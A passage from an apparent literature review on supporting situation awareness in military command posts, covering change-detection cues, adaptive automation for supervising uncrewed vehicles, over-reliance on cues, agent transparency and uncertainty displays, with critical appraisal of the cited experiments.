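However, watching for changes was the participants' only job. In the frigate simulation from *Supporting dynamic change detection*, the same kind of table helped only students who had nothing else to do. Those students spent 11.5 per cent of their time on it, nearly five times as much as the busier ones, and rated their mental load lower than students without it did (6.0 against 7.2 out of 10). The researchers suggest listing the most important changes first, instead of the most recent, which would make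 the table more useful to busy people but also introduce the risks of ranking.

The eye-tracking data from the frigate also show that gaze is a poor measure of understanding. Students in the multitasking experiment sometimes looked at a changed aircraft and still failed to act. In those cases, students with the table had looked at the aircraft or its entry for an average of 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for those without it.

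A tool that relies only on gaze would have counted these changes as seen and given no cue. Jei and colleagues' second version also checks whether the person acts, which avoids part of this problem, but only where the designers know the right action. If an officer sees six vehicles approaching a river and rightly decides to wait, such a tool cannot distinguish that officer from one who has not understood what the vehicles are for.

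### Automation that steps in

Software can point out what a busy operator has missed, or it can take over some of the operator's other work. Adaptive automation takes over work only when a rule indicates that the operator needs help. It is meant to lighten the load at busy times and keep people involved the rest of the time, which would reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested the idea with 16 young adults who supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. The participants identified targets that the drone found, redirected the robot when it got stuck, answered radio calls, and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on the map. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether enemy troops were in a certain sector.

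The automation identified the drone's targets. In some missions it never came on, and in others it always came on halfway through. In the adaptive missions it came on at the halfway point only if the participant had noticed too few of the four icon movements so far, with a threshold of 50 per cent. The researchers used missed changes, rather than workload itself, as a sign that the participant needed help.

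| Measure | No automation | Always on | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| SA questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The first two rows cover the second half of the missions, and the workload ratings cover whole missions. Both kinds of automation significantly improved all three results. Participants noticed more and reported less workload with adaptive automation than with automation that always came on, but SA scores did not differ significantly between the two.

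The improvement over no automation is some of the better evidence that taking work away from people can raise their SA, because the researchers asked questions with known answers. However, someone guessing yes or no would get about half of the questions right, so a score of 29.7 per cent suggests that many went unanswered. Part of the improvement may come only from people having more time to reply.

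The advantage of adapting is much harder to accept. Each participant did four adaptive missions, 64 in all, and the automation came on in 60 of them. It came on at the same point as in the other automated missions and did the same job. Participants therefore had almost identical help in the two conditions, and it is unclear how adapting could have raised the share of changes they noticed by a third. The difference could be due to chance, even with p below .02. A fair test would need a threshold that about half the participants met.

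A later experiment also casts doubt on the value of adjusting automation to performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for another. The groups did not perform significantly differently. The researchers had suspected that any change of level might help by renewing people's attention. But the level changed more often in the performance group, so they recommend pairing people across the groups and giving both members of each pair the same changes at the same moments.

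### Events that trigger no cue

All these tools need software that recognises an important event. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had programmed the events. The convoy tool could detect when a drone had been destroyed, and the adaptive automation could count missed changes because the simulation had generated them. A command post's software would have no record that a school had opened beside a naval base, so it could not detect that an analyst had failed to look at the school.

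Selective highlighting helps when the software can identify what matters. Jei and colleagues cite an experiment by Frame and colleagues (2022) in which people analysing military scenes did better when software highlighted only the relevant things, including weapons and gas canisters, than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. Selective highlighting also makes everything else look less important.

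Operators who get reliable cues may also stop scanning for themselves. Suppose that 20 important events occur in a shift and the software detects 16 of them. An operator without cues would notice eight of those 16 and two of the other four, or 10 in total. With cues, the operator notices all 16 but, having come to rely on the software, only 10 per cent of the four it was not built to detect. The total rises to 16.4, but the number of undetected events that the operator notices falls from two to 0.4. The cues do more harm than good if each of these events matters more than five times as much as an ordinary one, which is possible when an enemy tries something new.

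None of the cue experiments tested whether people scan less over time. Participants used the convoy tool for a single trial of about 20 minutes, which is too short for a habit to form, and most did not know it was there. An experimenter could test this by letting people work with cues for several days and then staging an event that triggers no cue.

A cue for one event can also draw attention away from another. In a preliminary experiment without automation, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants noticed only 13.3 per cent of icon movements that occurred while the ground robot's status bar was flashing, compared with 35.2 per cent while they were dealing with the drone. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the flashing may not explain the whole gap. Still, many flashing cues in a command post could worsen change blindness for everything else on the map.

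### Showing the software's reasons

A cue shows an officer where to look, but does not help them decide whether to accept a plan that software recommends. A display's transparency is how much it reveals of the software's aims, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) sets out the most influential transparency scheme, which has three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

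At level 1 the display shows the software's goal and the action it proposes, such as moving the battalion by the river to a nearby hill. At level 2 it adds the reasoning, for example that two enemy vehicles carry bridging equipment and the hill is out of range of their guns. At level 3 it adds the expected result and its estimated probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that the battalion will be clear before the enemy crosses.

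These levels describe awareness of the software, whereas Endsley's describe awareness of the situation. An officer could fully understand the recommendation and still be wrong about the battle if the software relied on an old report of where the guns were. The software's reasons help most when they include information the officer can compare with other knowledge.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the scheme with people who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. The first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because the software had not taken into account information such as the commander's intent. Someone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

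As the display revealed more, participants made better choices and trusted the software more, but their workload ratings did not rise. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and usability, so the result shows that transparency helped people choose between plans, but not that they knew more about the situation.

In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015), participants supervised a robot moving through a simulated city with one of three amounts of information about it. Transparency helped them trust the robot appropriately without excess workload, but did not improve their SA. Perhaps participants learned little about the surrounding streets from knowing more about the robot's reasons.

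*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe et al., 2022) reviews 17 experiments and reports a general trend in favour of transparency. When people responded to software's proposals or supervised it, transparency had promising effects on SA and performance without adding workload. The results varied with the task, the software, and how well designers had built the information into the main display. Seventeen experiments are few for so much variation, and a review of this kind cannot show how large the benefit would be in a command post.

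### Do explanations add to the load?

Workload ratings suggest that explanatory displays need not increase workload, at least in these experiments. But participants had time to read the screen and usually faced one recommendation at a time, so the experiments are a weak test of how the displays would affect a staff that receives hundreds of outputs an hour.

An explanation saves time only if it replaces other work. Suppose reading one takes 10 seconds and checking a recommendation from scratch takes a minute. Reading explanations then saves time overall if it makes more than one check in six unnecessary. If the officer would have accepted the recommendation without checking, the explanation adds 10 seconds, though it may still prevent a mistake. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, it saves a minute, but the officer skips the check that would have caught the error.

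Showing people the reasons for a machine's advice can help them reject bad advice, but adding more detail can reduce this benefit. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a US Army report, describes a test in which people guided a convoy with route-planning software that was sometimes wrong. When they knew little about their surroundings, seeing the software's reasons made them less likely to accept bad advice. They became more likely to accept it again when the display added details that made the situation more ambiguous, possibly because they could not resolve the ambiguity and deferred to the software. Seeing the reasons did not raise their workload, so measuring workload alone would not have revealed the problem.

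This favours brief reasons that an officer can check, such as "two vehicles carry bridging equipment, seen at 14:05", with a link to the video. A page of fluent argument from a language model takes longer to read and contains fewer verifiable facts.

### Displaying uncertainty

Uncertainty is the part of level 3 best supported by other work, since people in the weather and sensor experiments described earlier made better decisions when they could see how reliable a forecast or reading was. Much less evidence comes from military displays. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a test with software that identifies targets and places them on a digital map used by American forces. One design labeled each target with the probabilities, and another showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. The simulation paused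 at decision points so researchers could assess SA.

SA was highest with the labels. The researchers point out that labels make the probabilities visible without any action by the user, whereas the dots only work if people choose to look. This fits the behavior of the nuclear operators, who stopped scrolling to off-screen alarms once they became busy. But the study tested only two designs on a small sample, and people may not read a label even when it is visible. On a map with 200 targets, printed probabilities would also create a lot of clutter. Printing them only for targets near a friendly unit or on a strike list might be a compromise, although somebody would then have to decide which targets qualify.

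A displayed probability also has to be accurate. False reliability labels slowed the pairs in the target-hunting game. If software marks targets as 80 per cent likely to be tanks, about 80 in every 100 should turn out to be tanks. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 62 targets marked this way whose true identity they know. They would need another 62 to repeat the test in snow, and more for each kind of camouflage that might make the software's probabilities too high.
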